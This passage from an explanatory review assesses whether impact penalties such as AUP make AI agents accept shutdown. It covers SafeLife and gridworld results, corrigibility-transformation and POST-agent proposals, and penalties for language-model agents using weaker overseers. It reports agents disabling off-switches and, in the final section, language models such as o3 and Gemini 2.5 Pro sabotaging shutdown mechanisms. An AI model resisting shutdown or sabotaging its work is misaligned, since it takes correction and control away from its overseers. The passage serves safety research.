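Random auxiliary rewards like those in the gridworlds would have taken far too long to learn here, so the only auxiliary reward was a single number that a neural network computed from each view of the game. The network learned to compress the views this way while the agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and nobody chose what the number would measure. A second network then trained for a million steps to learn Q-values for this reward. Finally, the agent trained for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the AUP penalty.

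The table compares the AUP agent with one that trained on the task reward alone, using a standard learning algorithm called PPO.

| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO | AUP's task reward relative to PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build gray cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Build gray cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Build gray cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
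| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The size of the reduction is uncertain. In a second set of runs on the first task, with the same default settings, the AUP agent had just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28 percent. Most of the agents were also tested on the same eight levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, the default AUP agent had a side-effect score of 3.93, compared with 5.04 for PPO, and earned a reward of 26.1, compared with 32.1. Agents trained with a cruder penalty, which counted changed cells, caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks but earned less reward.

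The second set of runs also measured how much useful work the agent did under stronger penalties.

| Final penalty strength λ | Side-effect score | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty (PPO) | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.1, the penalty halves the side effects with almost no loss of task reward. Raising λ further reduces side effects mostly because the agent does less, and at λ = 5 it stops moving. Adding auxiliary rewards did not help. With eight instead of one, the task reward fell to 0.2, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more auxiliary rewards had improved AUP in the gridworlds.

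None of the four tasks tests shutdown, and adding an off-switch to SafeLife would probably reproduce the failure from Correction. The SafeLife agent uses the one-step formula without rollouts, so it could disable the switch early for almost no penalty. The network that supplies the auxiliary Q-values also stops training before the agent starts its task. Unless its training included shutdowns, the network could not predict that an agent gets no reward once it is off.

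Turner and colleagues point out that AUP restrains only the trained policy, so the agent can still make serious mistakes while it learns. If the off-switch is real, disabling it could be one of those mistakes.

### Does training on the penalty make an agent care about it?

The by-product claim assumes that the agent maximizes the penalized reward. The planners in Correction do this directly, because they calculate the penalty for each option before they move. In SafeLife, the penalty changes the rewards the agent receives during training, but the trained network doesn't have to calculate any penalty when it chooses an action.

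A SafeLife agent that walks around green cells may have learned to keep its attainable utility steady, or it may just have learned to avoid green cells. If the penalty depends only on green cells during training, both habits earn the same reward. But only the first would give the agent a reason to leave an off-switch alone when it meets one for the first time.

On one SafeLife task, the AUP agent earned 111 percent of PPO's reward. This is hard to explain if one assumes perfect optimization, because a perfect maximizer of the penalized reward can't earn more task reward than a perfect maximizer of the task reward alone. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may act as a "shaping reward", an extra signal that happens to help the agent learn its task. If so, the penalty affected training in a way one wouldn't predict from its role in the objective.

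Turner later argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reinforcement learning does not by default produce agents that primarily value their reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the agent may end up caring about something else. For AUP, this means subtracting a penalty from the reward doesn't guarantee an agent that tries to keep the penalty low.

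Training could still produce an agent that accepts shutdown. If people often switched the agent off during training, and the penalty reliably made interference unrewarding, the agent might learn to leave switches alone. But this habit might not carry over to switches unlike those in training. The formula covers every kind of off-switch only if the agent maximizes it, rather than having only learned from examples.

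### An agent that puts deference first

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values*, the framework that ranks AUP below deference, gives the agent five utilities in this order of priority:

1. deferring to the human
2. keeping the off-switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. low impact, measured by a version of AUP
5. the task itself

The basic theorem covers a single round. After sending a message, the agent can disable the switch and act, wait for the human's approval, or shut itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or turns it off. Neither side can see the full state of the world. The first utility is 1 for waiting and −1 for either of the other choices, so the objective explicitly rewards deference.

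The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five utilities, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. The weights fall from first to last, with gaps large enough to stop the lower utilities from together outweighing deference. If the task utility lies between −B and B, the theorem requires

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₄ > 2Bα₅ / c,

where c is the size of the smallest nonzero AUP penalty.

For example, if B = 1 and c = 0.1, weights of 34, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. An agent that waits scores at least 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10, even if it lies, has the largest possible impact and does as badly as possible on its task. An agent that disables the switch and acts scores at most −34 + 22 + 1 = −11, so waiting is always better.

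In this calculation, AUP makes the guarantee harder to achieve. Without the AUP term, the worst result for waiting rises to 11, while the best result for acting stays at −11. The deference weight has to be large partly because it must outweigh the impact penalty. The second utility isn't needed for this step either, because an agent that always waits never disables its switch.

The proofs in Nayebi's 2025 version use AUP only after establishing that the agent waits and tells the truth. A true message can still omit something important, and AUP makes the agent choose the truthful message with the least impact. The proof assumes that some truthful message always reduces the penalty to zero. This assumption seems strong, because the human may approve an action that uses up materials, and no message can undo that effect.

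Nayebi's version of AUP, called belief-AUP, averages the auxiliary utilities over the states that the agent thinks it might be in. The 2025 version compares the result with the present state of the world. The 2026 version compares it with what would happen if the agent did nothing while people and the environment carried on. This is a substantial improvement for shutdown, because the baseline now includes a person on the way to the switch. Nayebi also suggests an auxiliary utility that measures how likely somebody is to switch the agent off if it does nothing. The proofs don't need it, and designers who include it are explicitly adding shutdown to the penalty.

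A further theorem extends the result to many rounds and to agents that learn their utilities imperfectly. Its bound on the probability of failure is proportional to the errors in learning and planning. The theorem also covers agents that build other agents, but only because it defines building so that each new agent inherits the same five utilities. AUP's penalty doesn't require such inheritance, which is why the subagent problem arose.

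The theorem for many rounds also limits how much the agent can care about the future. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total reward possible in one round, where γ is the agent's discount factor. Nayebi writes that designers can meet these conditions by adjusting the weights if γ is below a limit of at most 1/3, and otherwise by clipping rewards.

The true limit without clipping appears to be lower, because raising one weight also raises the total that every margin has to exceed. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, and the total is more than 4α₄ because α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights. The condition then requires 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ has to be below 1/9. At that discount factor, a reward two steps away is worth about 1 percent of a reward now. The gridworld agents used a discount factor of 0.996.

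The rules of Nayebi's game ensure that the agent shuts down whenever the human chooses to turn it off. If a robot has to run its own shutdown routine, the engineers who build it must make sure that it does. Nayebi cautions in the 2026 version that the results are not a "turn-key solution" for current language models.

### Making the agent indifferent to shutdown

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes the agent's reward so that the agent has no reason to avoid shutdown or a change of goal, which the paper treats as versions of the same thing. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also whether to accept or reject a shutdown signal. Rejecting the signal requires no effort or resources. The agent's reward is a prediction of how much it would have received under its original goal by taking that action and rejecting the signal. It gets this reward whether it accepts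 or rejects, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts.

The robot from the first example shows why this works. It is three moves from its square, and people are about to switch it off. Suppose it can now ignore the shutdown signal, and that δ is 0.05.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Transformed reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk and reject shutdown | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Walk and accept shutdown | 0 | 0.86 |
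| Disable the switch and reject shutdown | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Disable the switch and accept shutdown | 0.729 | 0.779 |

Under the original goal, the robot would walk and ignore the signal. Disabling the switch would only waste a step, because the robot can refuse without losing anything. The transformed reward keeps the preference for walking but makes accepting slightly better than refusing, so the robot walks and lets people switch it off. The robot also ignores future rewards (its discount factor is 0), so it has no reason to stay on for later steps. Hudson proves that the method doesn't reduce performance as long as nobody sends a signal. The method doesn't discourage the agent from disabling a switch if doing so has no downside, so designers have to add one.

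Hudson tested the method in a modified version of Leike and colleagues' gridworld with a freezing tile. The agent crosses two tiles, one that sends a legitimate shutdown signal and one that sends an illegitimate signal, each with 90 percent probability. It can press buttons to disable the tiles. The table shows results from 64 training runs, for levels where only the legitimate tile was active.

| Training | Accepted shutdown | Pressed the disabling button |
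| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformed reward | 92% | 0% |
| Task reward only | 8% | 0% |
| Task reward plus 128 for accepting shutdown | 9% | 0% |
| Task reward, with no option to refuse | 2% | 80% |

Since the tile sends a signal only 90 percent of the time, the first agent accepted almost every signal it received. The last agent could not refuse a signal, so it usually disabled the tile instead, an example of the survival incentive in a trained network.

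The third row is relevant to whether trained agents learn to do what their reward favors. The agent got 32 for reaching the goal and 128 for accepting shutdown, so a good maximizer would have accepted whenever it could. It almost never did. All the agents had first practiced on example routes in which they rejected shutdown, and this agent's later training didn't undo the habit. Hudson argues that the transformed reward is easier to learn because it favors accepting at every step, whether or not a signal arrives. An AUP agent would be penalized for disabling its switch only when it did so, so in this respect its reward is closer to the third row's than the first's.

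In Hudson's second gridworld, an agent collects ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update that makes it collect only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, agents with the transformed reward accepted about 98 percent of updates, while those with only the task reward rejected about 95 percent. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking 0.33 pieces of it on average, compared with 7.82 for the standard agents.

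Neither experiment included an impact penalty. Hudson mentions AUP as a possible addition, because an agent that accepts updates may do permanent damage before people send one. AUP would then serve the original purpose of impact penalties, which is to prevent such damage, while the transformed reward makes the agent accept shutdown.

Thornley proposes changing the agent's preferences instead, making it a POST-agent. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory's length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. The agent prefers finding two coins to finding one if it will run for ten steps either way. But it has no preference between running for ten steps and running for twenty, so it has no reason to give up anything to delay shutdown.

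Thornley and colleagues trained such agents with a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. In their gridworlds, an agent could press a button to delay shutdown and collect coins on the way. The trained agents learned to choose randomly between short and long runs, and to collect coins effectively in each. An agent that presses the delay button about half the time has not learned to avoid interfering with its shutdown. But Thornley argues that having no preference between short and long runs would keep an agent from giving something up to influence when it shuts down.

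As Hudson describes the proposal, the agent makes decisions as though it can't affect how long it will run. Hudson objects that very unlikely outcomes could then dominate its choices. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to a short run and a long one, although the long one has a real probability of only 0.001. Plan A earns 1 if the run is short and nothing if it is long, while plan B earns nothing if the run is short and 10 if it is long. The agent chooses plan B because its weighted value is 5, compared with 0.5 for plan A. But plan B's actual expected value is 0.01, compared with about 1 for plan A.

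### AUP-style penalties for language models

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as computer commands, so designers can't easily list all its possible actions or learn exact Q-values for them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid this by replacing AUP's Q-values with scores from other models. One model proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. A group of weaker models, the overseers, then scores the same actions. The system chooses the action a with the highest value of

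U(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |,

where U is the first model's rating, qᵢ is the score from the i-th overseer, and a₀ is a cautious default action. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. An action gets a large penalty if their scores for it differ from their scores for the default.

The penalty strength, λ, adjusts automatically after each action. It changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm that action did, from 0 to 1, α is the harm rate the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to undo the increase from one fully harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm rate eventually falls to α or below, provided the default action is always harmless and the overseers score every other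 action differently from it.

One test of the method used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games with moral choices. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers, watching for different problems such as harm and dishonesty. In one game without the penalty, the agent had a violation rate of 21.5 percent and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 10 percent, the rate fell to 10.9 percent and the reward to 49.0. Always choosing the action with the fewest violations cut the rate to 0 and the reward to 35.0. The method also let weaker overseers limit the damage from a stronger coding agent instructed to sabotage its work.

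This approach doesn't require the model that proposes actions to have learned to avoid impact, because the system calculates the penalty every time it chooses an action. However, neither the games nor the coding tasks had an off-switch, so the results don't test whether impact penalties make agents accept shutdown as a by-product.

There is also less reason to expect this approach to protect the switch than there is with AUP. Unlike AUP's penalty, an overseer that scores honesty or fairness doesn't measure the agent's ability to pursue other goals, so it may give the same score whether or not the switch still works. Designers could add an overseer that checks the switch, but that would protect it directly rather than as a by-product.

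The self-adjusting λ is another problem for shutdown. It keeps falling while things go well and rises only after some harm has occurred, which is too late if the agent has permanently disabled its off-switch. This approach makes sense for frequent, minor violations, but Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Do language models resist shutdown?

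Some language models resist shutdown, at least in tests. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task. Live Science's article about this Palisade Research study, *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, also lists OpenAI's o3 among the models that resisted.

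*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), a journal article by the same team, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, reports that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 96 to 98 percent) despite explicit instructions not to. This is the highest rate observed, not an average over models. The rates depended on the wording of the prompt, including how clearly it told the model to allow shutdown. All the models named above date from 2025.

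Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. The company's interpretability team read the model's reasoning and concluded that it resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the prompt said that complying with shutdown took priority over the task.

The team contrasts this explanation with self-preservation, but an agent can have a survival incentive without valuing its own existence. If Gemini interfered with shutdown to complete its task, it had such an incentive, although a language model following a prompt may not be maximizing anything.

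The remedy that worked for Gemini was an explicit instruction about shutdown, and neither team tested an impact penalty. Researchers could test one by adding Overman and Bayati's method to the same environment. To stay close to AUP, the overseers would estimate how well the model could do on various unrelated tasks after each proposed command, compared with after doing nothing. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, a command that disables the shutdown mechanism should raise all these estimates and receive a large penalty. The overseers would have to look far enough ahead to predict the shutdown, since a one-step comparison could miss it, as it did in Correction.
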